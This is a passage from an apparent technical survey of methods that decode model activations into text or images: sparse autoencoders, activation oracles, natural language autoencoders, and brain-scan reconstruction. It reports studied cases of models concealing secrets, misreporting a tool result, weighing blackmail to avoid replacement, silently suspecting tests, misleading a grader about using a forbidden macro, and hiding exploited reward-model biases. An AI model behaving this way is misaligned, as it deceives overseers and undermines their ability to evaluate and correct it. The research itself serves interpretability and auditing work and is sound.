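Scale is the main obstacle to using the method on current models. The largest model Huang and colleagues studied was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and they looked only at selected attention heads in it. They also had to train decoders on inputs relevant to each task. A set of samples isn't an explanation until someone reads them and works out what they have in common. For the addition model, they tried using a language model, Claude 3, to do this, and it identified the main information in almost every case.

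## Language models that describe activations in text

Researchers can also describe an activation without generating sample inputs. A sparse autoencoder splits the activation into parts that a person can name one at a time. More recent methods train a language model to write the whole description.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) rebuilds an activation from a few entries of a learned dictionary. Each entry is a direction $d_i$, a list of numbers as long as the activation, and the rebuilt activation is a weighted sum:

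$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

A one-layer network computes the weights $f_i$ from $h$, and none of them can be negative. Training adjusts this network, the dictionary and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term keeps the copy accurate. The second penalises the total weight, which pushes most of the weights to zero. Suppose the dictionary contains $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the activation is $(3, 4)$. The first two entries can rebuild it with weights of 3 and 4, a total of 7. The third can rebuild it alone with a weight of 5, which gives a smaller penalty.

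*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* applied the method to two small models in 2023 and found directions that each seemed to stand for a single concept. Its main advantage over probes is that nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand. But the directions come without labels, so a person or a language model has to look at the texts that give each direction its highest weights and guess what those texts have in common. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes, a label that performs well may fail when the data change. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) skips the example texts and trains language models to write a label from the direction alone.

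Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that SAEs have gaps in their coverage that are hard to predict, and that describing activations as a weighted sum of fixed concepts limits what SAEs can express. For example, an SAE would probably represent the idea that a user writing in English is "really" a Russian speaker as separate entries for the user, English and Russian, without showing how they relate.

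### Activation oracles

A sentence can express that relation, but a language model can write it only if the model can take an activation as input. Early methods inserted activations into the prompt of an ordinary language model and had it continue the text. In 2024, Pan and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) broadened the training and tested the model on tasks unlike those it was trained on. An *activation oracle* is a *verbalizer* (a language model that turns another model's activation into text) trained on questions with known answers.

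The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. A researcher gives it a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", in which each of the first two question marks is a placeholder for one activation. At the oracle's layer 1, the program adds each activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the matching placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

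The fraction rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$ without changing its direction. If $h_i = (0, 10)$ and $v_i = (3, 4)$, the program adds $(6, 8)$ and gets $(6, 18)$. The oracle therefore receives no information about the original activation's length.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about hidden instructions. The model under study has instructions to behave like a pirate, say, and the oracle has to describe its tone from the activations.
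- Yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive.
- Context prediction. The oracle receives activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens that come before or after them.

Context prediction needs no labels, so it can use any text. In a test on one model, with the total fixed at 400,000 examples, a mixture with 60% context prediction beat a mixture with none on most measures. Training takes little compute, about 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters.

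The hardest tests used models with secrets. In one, researchers fine-tuned 20 models to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a model followed encoded instructions and concealed them. The oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier method, but prompting the model to reveal the secret worked better. The oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, before the secrets were added. The secret word was not in the prompt, so the oracle can't have found it by recovering the prompt.

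But at 21%, the oracle was usually wrong, and it has not been trained to express doubt. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports vague answers and confidently made-up ones, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports only modest gains from better training data. A deeper problem is the shortage of known answers, since researchers know what instructions they gave a model but rarely know why it acted as it did.

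### The two halves of a natural language autoencoder

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) pairs a verbalizer with a *reconstructor*, which tries to rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's text. The score is how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, so the method doesn't need known answers. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar design in 2023. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed NLAs at Anthropic and applied them to the company's largest models.

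The verbalizer has the same architecture as the model under study. Its fixed prompt contains a request to describe an activation and a placeholder token. The network normally looks up a starting vector for each token, but the program replaces the placeholder's vector with the activation, scaled to a fixed length much greater than that of an ordinary starting vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. It samples its words at random, so a second run on the same activation gives a different text.

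The reconstructor is a copy of the model under study that ends at layer $\ell$, the layer the activation came from. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt that presents it as a summary of some text. Let $r$ be the reconstructor's activation at the last token of that prompt. A learned linear map turns it into the rebuilt activation:

$$\hat{h} = Ar + c$$

The map is necessary because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, $r$ is the state of a network that has just processed a description in a prompt, while the target is the state of a network that has processed the original text.

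If $z$ is the description, the two halves together have the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\,\|h - AR(z)\|^2$$

where $AV$ is the verbalizer and $AR$ the reconstructor. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$. Every activation is first scaled to length 1, so the loss from guessing is $1 - \|\bar{h}\|^2$. If the average activation had a length of 0.6, guessing would give a loss of 0.64, and an NLA with a loss of 0.192 would have an FVE of $1 - 0.192/0.64 = 0.7$.

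### Training on summaries, then on reconstruction

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never processed an activation from a later layer in place of a token's starting vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address this with a *warm start*. They cut passages off at random points, save the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the truncated text. They then train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. The warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

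The instructions told Claude to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words, and to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions steer Claude's answers and introduce unknown biases. The verbalizer learned from Claude's summaries to write descriptions that sound like a train of thought, so such a description from an NLA is weak evidence that the activation encodes one.

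After the warm start, each training step works as follows.

1. Take a batch of activations and sample several descriptions of each.
2. Adjust the reconstructor slightly to reduce its squared error on these descriptions.
3. Give each description the reward $-\|h - AR(z)\|^2$, and adjust the verbalizer to make descriptions with high rewards more probable.

The third step is reinforcement learning, which suits the problem because words are discrete, so the verbalizer can't improve a description by changing a word slightly. In the versions for open models, training compares several descriptions of the same activation. If four descriptions leave errors of 0.20, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40, the first two are below the average of 0.30 and become more probable, while the other two become less probable. In practice, the team used the logarithm of the error, but they now suspect that the plain error gives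 better writing.

Nothing in the loss requires readable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add a penalty on how far the verbalizer drifts from its state after the warm start:

$$\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(AV \,\|\, AV_{\text{init}}) = \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV}\left[\log \frac{AV(z \mid h)}{AV_{\text{init}}(z \mid h)}\right]$$

A description incurs a large penalty if the initial verbalizer would have assigned it a very low probability, as it would a string of garbled tokens. In some early runs without a warm start, the text did degenerate into garble while the FVE kept rising.

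The final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8 for the models studied, so 20% to 40% of the variance was still unexplained. FVE rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the number of steps by about the same factor. The descriptions also became more informative on five tests with known answers, but some gains were small. On a set of classification questions, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%, so nearly all of its accuracy on that test came from the warm start.

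Chalnev independently arrived at almost the same design in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, using Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The warm start used about 50,000 examples like those used to train activation oracles instead of Claude's summaries, and descriptions were at most 128 tokens long. The rebuilt activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the originals. This isn't comparable to an FVE of 0.8, because always guessing the average activation gives a positive cosine similarity but an FVE of zero.

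Chalnev was more sceptical. The descriptions usually got the topic right but were mostly guesses about the surrounding text. For a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. The descriptions also left out much of the information in the activations. For multiplications with two-digit answers, a linear probe could read the first digit of the answer from the activation every time, but the description contained that digit only about half the time and never gave the whole answer.

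Anthropic has released NLAs for several open models. One has an FVE of 0.752 on its training data, according to the Hugging Face page for *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) fed SAE directions to a released verbalizer and sometimes got reasonable labels, but they did not know why this worked.

### Checking descriptions by editing them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in several case studies, most of them with Claude Opus 4.6. In the simplest, the model has to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It usually ends the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's descriptions already mention a rabbit at the line break, before the model starts the second line. An earlier Anthropic study found the same kind of planning in Claude Haiku 3.5.

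To check whether the plan matters, the team edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two rebuilt activations, $\Delta$, is a direction that should stand for the edit. They added it to the model's real activation at the line break:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

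With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or more, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where the earlier study had located the planning.

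The word "mouse" appears in the edited description, so the edit may have made the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit added no number that the model could repeat. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although it always gave an odd number without the code. The descriptions mentioned the reward. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in them and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when steered with a random direction.

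The behaviour was fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered it, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service. If an edited word such as "penalty" changes the behaviour, the reconstructor has learned to turn that word into an effective direction. This is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, because other researchers have trained models to produce such directions from text without reading any activation first.

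The other case studies relied on outside evidence. For the unexpected replies in Russian, the team looked at five conversations in which the model switched languages, each to a different one. The descriptions always mentioned the right language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned another foreign language. One prompt contained the word "vodka", but the model still answered in Russian when the team replaced it with "champagne". This case is the most convincing because the descriptions led the team to predict the malformed training data before finding it, and anyone with access to the data could check the prediction.

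When the rigged tool returned 492 and the model reported 491, the descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool. A separate method, which uses SAE features to trace what influenced an output, gave broadly similar results. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while the model read the question, and both numbers influenced the answer, though the model's own did so more strongly. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the team concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

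### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves better because it recognises the test. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they might also suspect one without writing it. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so in a transcript that contains no mention of a test, but at one point the NLA's description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

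Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a language model grade the descriptions of the activations at those tokens. They counted the model as aware of being evaluated in a transcript if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive behaviour in coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude's website. Among 50 of the company's own coding sessions, the measure flagged two, both about designing evaluations.

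The rates depend heavily on the rule that one description in 50 is enough to count a transcript as aware. If the NLA wrongly mentioned an evaluation in one description out of a thousand, independently each time, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware, rising to 39% if it did so in one out of a hundred. The low rates in ordinary conversations are therefore reassuring, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the measure only to compare conditions. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the measure detected them, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely fell on the relevant passage.

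The team then tried to change the model's suspicion that it was being tested, to see whether the measure changed too. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within the noise. In six evaluations, they also steered the model with a direction taken from prompts that stated it was being tested. Adding the direction raised the measure every time, and subtracting the direction lowered it.

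These results show that the measure responds to signs of testing, but they are weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested. A verbalizer that only recognised the format of a benchmark would also respond to more realistic prompts, and some of the descriptions counted as showing awareness did little more than name SWE-bench. Steering the model with a direction about tests might also make the verbalizer write about tests even if the model hasn't concluded that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that probes might detect unspoken awareness too.

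Anthropic used NLAs before releasing Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one training transcript, Mythos Preview used a macro against instructions, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The NLA descriptions suggested that it was trying to mislead the grader. The team planned to keep using NLAs to check for unspoken awareness in later audits.

Anthropic continued to examine its models' internal states in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which includes these analyses in its discussion of how far to trust the alignment tests. cheema (2026) writes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the November report on Claude Mythos 5.2 found evaluation awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge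 counted the transcript only if the internal evidence connected the awareness to a choice the model made. That is a stricter standard than a single mention in 50 descriptions. But cheema refers only to "interpretability tools", so the figure can't be attributed to NLAs.

### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Anthropic also tested NLAs on a model whose secret the researchers knew. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that lists 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One is a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover the cause of the odd behaviour. It succeeded only if it showed that the model knew it was exploiting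 documented biases, so noticing the chocolate wasn't enough.

The comparison varied the auditor's tools and how much of the model's training data it could search.

| Training data the auditor could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% wins, even with other interpretability tools | 12% to 15% wins |
| Early training text only, including the invented documents | Search alone worked well | No benefit |
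| All training data | Less success than with the early text only | More wins than without an NLA |

SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition. They had features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of a reward model's bias. Both the SAE and the NLA were trained on general text that didn't include the invented documents. The NLA had one advantage: its two halves started as copies of the misaligned model, so they already contained traces of what that model had learned. An auditor of a real model could also build an NLA from copies of that model.

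The first row matters most for oversight, because nobody may know which training data caused a problem, or the problem may have no single cause in the data. The auditor's success rate rose from under 3% to at least 12%, a large relative improvement, but it still failed in more than five out of six attempts. The NLA mainly helped the auditor connect a behaviour it had already noticed with the motive behind it, and didn't help it find significantly more of the odd behaviours.

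The choice of layer probably made the result look stronger than it was. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, where an earlier study of the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know the secret would have had no reason to prefer the layer near the middle.

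### Why leave out the question

An activation oracle answers a researcher's question about an activation, whereas an NLA describes the activation without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring NLAs in audits. The first is that auditors often don't know what to ask, as with the replies in Russian.

Their second reason is that an oracle's answer can be weaker evidence, because the question may suggest it. If a researcher asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may guess from the wording. An NLA that mentions Russian unprompted has no such hint. The team also trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10 points. One oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks.

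Both reasons seem right for the Russian case, but the second needs a qualification. An NLA gets no hint from a question, but its warm start biases it toward what descriptions usually contain. A general description may also leave out the property an overseer cares about. The summary of activation oracles on Anthropic's alignment blog presents them as probes "on demand" because a researcher only has to write down the property. The two kinds of verbalizer can also share training. Oracles that started from an NLA's verbalizer did better than oracles without earlier training on activations, but pretraining on context prediction was often about as good and took less computation.

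### Errors, cost and the choice of layer

NLAs *confabulate*, meaning they make fluent but false claims. In the rhyme experiment, the descriptions included quotations that were nowhere in the prompt, such as a line about wearing a white jacket. The rate of such errors stayed roughly flat during training, even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and for claims that recur over several tokens, then seek confirmation by other methods. Their checks for confabulation cover only claims about the text, not the claims about the model's reasoning that an overseer most needs to verify.

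The computation required limits where an overseer can use the method. For Gemma-3-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours, to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Karvonen and colleagues needed 90 GPU-hours, on a somewhat newer GPU, to train an oracle for a model more than twice that size. Running the method also takes a lot of computation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript, at 500 tokens per description, means generating five million tokens. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* reports that a small penalty on length makes descriptions about 40% shorter with a fairly small loss of FVE. That would still leave three million tokens, so an auditor has to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine.

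Each NLA also covers only one layer, and the rhyme and the audit both show how much the choice of layer matters. It describes what the activation encodes, but not how the model computed it or what later layers do with it. No one can trace a sentence in the description to a particular part of the activation. Some information may also be impossible to express in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model might be unable to describe *backdoors*, hidden triggers that switch on a behaviour, even though other methods can detect them.

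## Telling the model's information from the decoder's own

A natural language autoencoder can quote a line that was never in the prompt, because its verbalizer is a language model and can write plausible lines whether or not the activation encodes them. Image decoders have the same problem. A decoder that can produce convincing pictures or paragraphs has learned what they are usually like, and it can use this to fill in whatever the activation lacks.

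### When the activation carries little information

Bayes's rule shows how this happens. For an input $x$ and an activation $h$,

$$p(x \mid h) = \frac{p(h \mid x)\,p(x)}{\sum_{x'} p(h \mid x')\,p(x')}$$

Only the likelihood, $p(h \mid x)$, depends on the network. If $h$ is about equally probable whatever the input was, the likelihoods cancel out and leave $p(x)$, the prior.

Suppose half of all photographs show beaches, 30% show streets and 20% show kitchens, and the input was a photograph of a kitchen. Using likelihoods made up for this example, an ideal decoder would draw its samples as follows.

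| Information in $h$ | Likelihood of $h$ for beach, street, kitchen | Beach | Street | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | 11% | 7% | 82% |
| Weak | 0.32, 0.32, 0.36 | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| None | all equal | 50% | 30% | 20% |

In the bottom row the decoder usually produces a beach that looks as sharp as the kitchens in the top row, because the sharpness comes from the decoder's training on photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder blurred whatever the activation did not determine, so viewers could see that something was missing, but a decoder that draws samples fills in those details without any visible sign.

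A decoder with no information will also be right fairly often. If the test photographs come in the same proportions, it picks the right kind of scene 38% of the time ($0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2$). If it makes five pictures and a researcher keeps the one closest to the original, the chance that at least one of the five shows the right kind of scene is 87%.

### Pictures from brain scans

Neuroscientists have already had to deal with this problem. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, and the pattern across voxels corresponds to a model's activation. The Natural Scenes Dataset contains scans of eight people looking at photographs, with up to 30,000 scans per person. Takagi and Nishimoto introduced a method that reconstructs the photographs with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. Shortly afterwards, their paper *Improving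 visual image reconstruction from human brain activity using latent diffusion models* (2023) summarised and extended the method.

1. For each training photograph, compute a compressed version of the image and a list of numbers that represents the meaning of its captions (its CLIP text features).
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts both from the voxels.
3. For a new scan, turn the predicted compressed image into a rough picture.
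4. Have Stable Diffusion redraw the rough picture, guided by the predicted text features.

The reconstructions resembled the right photograph more than another test photograph 74.3% of the time, as measured with one image-recognition network. Guessing would give 50%. Takagi and Nishimoto later noticed that about 7% of the test photographs were in Stable Diffusion's training data, but leaving these out didn't change the score. The generator's memory of particular photographs therefore doesn't explain the result. The check doesn't show whether the test photographs were too similar to the ones people had viewed in the training scans.

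Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, found that they were. The dataset's photographs fell into about 40 clusters, each describable by a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis", and the test photographs came from the same clusters. The researchers then ran the method, and a similar one called Brain-Diffuser, on a dataset whose test photographs belong to categories absent from training. The pictures still looked realistic but resembled the originals much less. Even when the person had looked at a simple geometric shape, the methods produced realistic but wrong pictures. An older method, iCNN, gave faithful results on both datasets. Two of the researchers had helped to develop iCNN, so the comparison isn't neutral, but the failure on geometric shapes doesn't depend on it.

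Shirakawa and colleagues also measured how specific the predicted features were by checking whether the features predicted from a scan were closer to the photograph the person had seen than to any of 8,859 training photographs. The CLIP features in Brain-Diffuser almost never passed this test, while some of iCNN's features did moderately well. When the researchers removed a whole cluster, such as skiing, from the training data, the predictions for skiing photographs drifted towards other clusters. For many clusters, no predictions landed in the right one.

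The regression step explains much of this. For a new scan, linear regression predicts a weighted sum of the features $y_i$ of the training photographs:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i m_i\, y_i$$

The scan affects only the weights $m_i$. If the training features lie in a few clusters, the predictions stay near those clusters whatever the scan contains. Shirakawa and colleagues call this *output dimension collapse*. In their simulations, the problem went away when the same amount of training data covered enough clusters.

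In the most striking test, the researchers shuffled each voxel's values across the test scans, which removed any connection between the scans and the photographs. They generated five pictures per scan and kept the one most similar to the test photograph, and the results still looked convincing. Takagi and Nishimoto had chosen the pictures in their first paper this way. The selection made those illustrations look better but didn't raise the accuracy scores, which averaged all five pictures. Their follow-up displayed pictures picked at random.

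The scores have a different weakness. Suppose the test photographs divide evenly into $k$ categories, and a method recovers the category perfectly but nothing else. It will then pick the right photograph out of a pair with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

A method that only told broad categories of picture apart would score 75% with two categories and 95% with ten. A score of 74.3% could therefore come from distinguishing just two categories.

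A fairer test compares two pictures made with the same prior. The same method produces both from different brain patterns, and human raters choose the one that better matches the original. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of the field, compiles results from such tests with 500 raters. For pictures that people had actually seen, Takagi and Nishimoto's method scored 49.6%, no better than guessing, while Brain-Diffuser scored 80.1% and iCNN 74.5%. Shirakawa and colleagues had concluded that such reconstructions are largely a combination of classification and hallucination. Brain-Diffuser's pictures clearly depend on the scan, but a method that recovered only the category could also do well on this test.

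The pictures persuaded people because they looked realistic. Shirakawa and colleagues point out that realism used to be good evidence of accuracy, since it was hard to achieve any other way. Suppose one reconstruction in ten is accurate, and accurate ones always look realistic. If only 1% of the inaccurate ones look realistic, then 92% of the realistic pictures are accurate. If a generator makes 95% of the inaccurate ones look realistic, only about 10% of the realistic pictures are accurate.

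### A reference autoencoder for image classifiers

Decoders also lose information, and a viewer may blame the network for the loss. Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, suggest a way to tell the decoder's losses from the network's. They train a decoder to rebuild pictures from one layer of a finished classifier. They also train a *reference autoencoder* with the same architecture, whose encoder learns to preserve the picture rather than classify it. If a detail is missing only from the classifier's reconstruction, the classifier discarded it. If it is missing from both reconstructions, the decoder or the size of the layer may be responsible.

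On small greyscale pictures of clothing, the average reconstruction errors were as follows.

| Layer | From the classifier | From the reference autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth from last | 1.93 | 1.87 |
| Third from last | 4.56 | 3.63 |
| Last | 28.6 | 8.48 |

The classifier had discarded almost nothing by the fifth layer from the end but a great deal by the last one, which has only ten numbers. For pictures of handbags, neither the reference nor the classifier's reconstruction from the last layer kept the fine texture, so its absence isn't evidence about the classifier. The reference kept the shades of grey but the classifier's reconstruction didn't, which suggests that the classifier had dropped them. For a picture of a sandal that the classifier misclassified, the holes had disappeared from its reconstruction by the third layer from the end, although the reference still showed a sandal.

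The comparison is less useful for detecting what a decoder adds. The last layer's reconstructions showed very similar, "prototypical" handbags, and Schneider and Vlachos attribute the prototype to the classifier. But it may come from the decoder, because if a layer encodes only "handbag", a decoder trained to minimise squared error will output the average of the handbags in its training data.

### Verbalizers that answer from their own knowledge

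Language models contain far more knowledge than an image decoder, so a verbalizer can fill in more from its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a verbalizer's output comes from the *target*, the model under study. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who tested generative classifiers.) They define privileged information as information that an observer can get from the target's internal states but not by prompting it.

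They studied two methods on models with about 8 billion parameters. Pan and colleagues' Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a verbalizer to answer questions about the activations of a whole passage. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into the prompt of a copy of the model with no further training. The process is repeated for every layer, and a question counts as correct if any of the resulting answers is right.

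The first experiment used questions from earlier evaluations of these methods, such as which currency is used in a country mentioned in the text. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question but no activations.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

A model can answer these questions just as well without the activations, so we can't use them to determine whether a verbalizer obtains privileged information.

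The second experiment checked whether the activations contain enough of the text for a verbalizer to answer in the same way. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to turn Llama's activations back into text, then had an ordinary Llama answer from the recovered text alone. Given the activations of all the tokens, the separate model recovered the text nearly word for word, and the answers matched or beat LIT's on four of the six question sets. They were worse on the two about athletes, at 58% against LIT's 66% for playing positions and 76% against 84% for sports. Li and colleagues state that this inversion always did better than LIT when both used a single layer, but their results for athletes contradict this.

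Text recovered from only one activation kept the structure of the input but changed the details. "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became a sentence about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005. The activation seems to have encoded something like "a team moved to a stadium", and the model supplied a famous stadium.

For the third experiment, Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country, a favourite food, a favourite sport and three other attributes. They trained the target, but not the verbalizer, on thousands of biographies and interviews about these people. They then ran the target on "My name is" followed by one of the names, and asked the verbalizer about that person. The table gives LIT's results for the country attribute with Llama as the target.

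| Facts in the target's training | Example | LIT named the right country |
|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan | 72% |
| Shuffled between people | Mohammad Aziz, from France | 3% |
| Invented names and places | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria | 0% |

In the shuffled version, LIT named the country typical of the name in 94% of cases. With invented names and places, both methods scored zero on all six attributes, although the target could complete sentences about these facts with 50% to 92% accuracy.

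The target may have learned a fact that its activations don't encode at the moment it reads a name. A follow-up by Li and colleagues suggests that this explains part of the failure. They invented a larger set of 200 people with at most ten possible answers per attribute, trained the verbalizer on 160 of them, and tested it on the other 40. LIT was right 15% to 33% of the time, depending on the attribute. A linear probe on the same target did about as well, at 18% to 38%, so the activations may not have contained much for either method to find. Even so, a reliable verbalizer should have indicated uncertainty instead of answering "Pakistan". The output stayed fluent and followed the prior, as in the bottom row of the beach example.

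The reverse experiment avoids this ambiguity because the verbalizer had learned the invented facts and the target had not. An accurate description of the information in the target would therefore score zero. LIT scored 12% to 45% and Patchscopes 24% to 50%, and the correct answers can only have come from the verbalizer.

The answer can also come from the question. For a text about a New Zealand coin, LIT correctly named the New Zealand dollar when asked "What is the official currency?", but it named the fifty-cent coin in response to three other neutral wordings. When the question included a claim that the currency must be the shekel, LIT answered that it was the shekel.

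### Controls an evaluator can run

Each of these controls removes one possible source of a correct answer. The table lists the explanation each control tests and the result that would rule out that explanation.

| Control | What the evaluator does | Explanation it tests | Ruled out if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled activations | Gives the decoder the activation of a different input | The output is generic enough to fit any input | Accuracy falls sharply |
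| No activation | Gives a comparable model only the text and the question | The transcript was enough | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Random network | Gives the target random weights and trains a new decoder on it | The result doesn't depend on anything the target learned | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Mismatched knowledge | Teaches the target facts that the verbalizer doesn't have | The verbalizer supplied the facts | Accuracy stays well above guessing |

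For shuffled activations, Zhang and colleagues propose a measure of how far a score depends on the signal. If $S$ is the score for a decoded output $\hat{x}$ against the true input $x$, then

$$\Lambda = \mathbb{E}\left[S(\hat{x}(h), x)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[S(\hat{x}(h_{\text{swap}}), x)\right]$$

where $h_{\text{swap}}$ is the activation of another input. They haven't yet validated the measure, but it shows why the choice of swap matters. Suppose a decoder scores 80%, falls to 50% with activations from other categories, and scores 78% with activations from the same category. Thirty points then depend on the activation, but only two depend on anything more specific than the category. For a verbalizer, the equivalent is to swap activations between two conversations on the same topic. It is safer to swap whole activations than to scramble each entry separately, as Shirakawa and colleagues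 did with voxels, because a decoder might fail on a scrambled pattern simply for being unlike anything in its training data.

The control without an activation is especially relevant to natural language autoencoders. Their warm start used summaries from a language model that had only the text, so the trained verbalizer's descriptions need to contain something true that such summaries lack. The comparison model has to be as capable as the verbalizer and answer in the same format. Li and colleagues counted only the first 20 tokens of each answer in their tests, which put the wordier text-only models at a disadvantage.

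An untrained transformer with random weights is a useful control because it still gives different prompts different activations, so a new decoder could learn to describe prompts from those activations. The evaluator has to train a new decoder because the old one would probably fail on the unfamiliar activations, which would make the original result look better than it was.

Some verbalizers have reported information that the model had and they lacked. Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracles, for instance, sometimes identified the secret words of models they had never trained on. The audit of the modified Claude Haiku 3.5 is harder to interpret, because both halves of its natural language autoencoder started as copies of the misaligned model. When a description mentioned the biases of reward models, the verbalizer might have been drawing on its own training on the invented documents. In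 that case, the auditor would still have learned something true about the model, because the verbalizer was copied from it, but not necessarily what the activation encoded.

### Why decoders need a prior anyway

Decoders should still have some prior, because a decoder whose prior is too weak can return patterns that match the activation but that nobody can read, as Mahendran and Vedaldi's search did.

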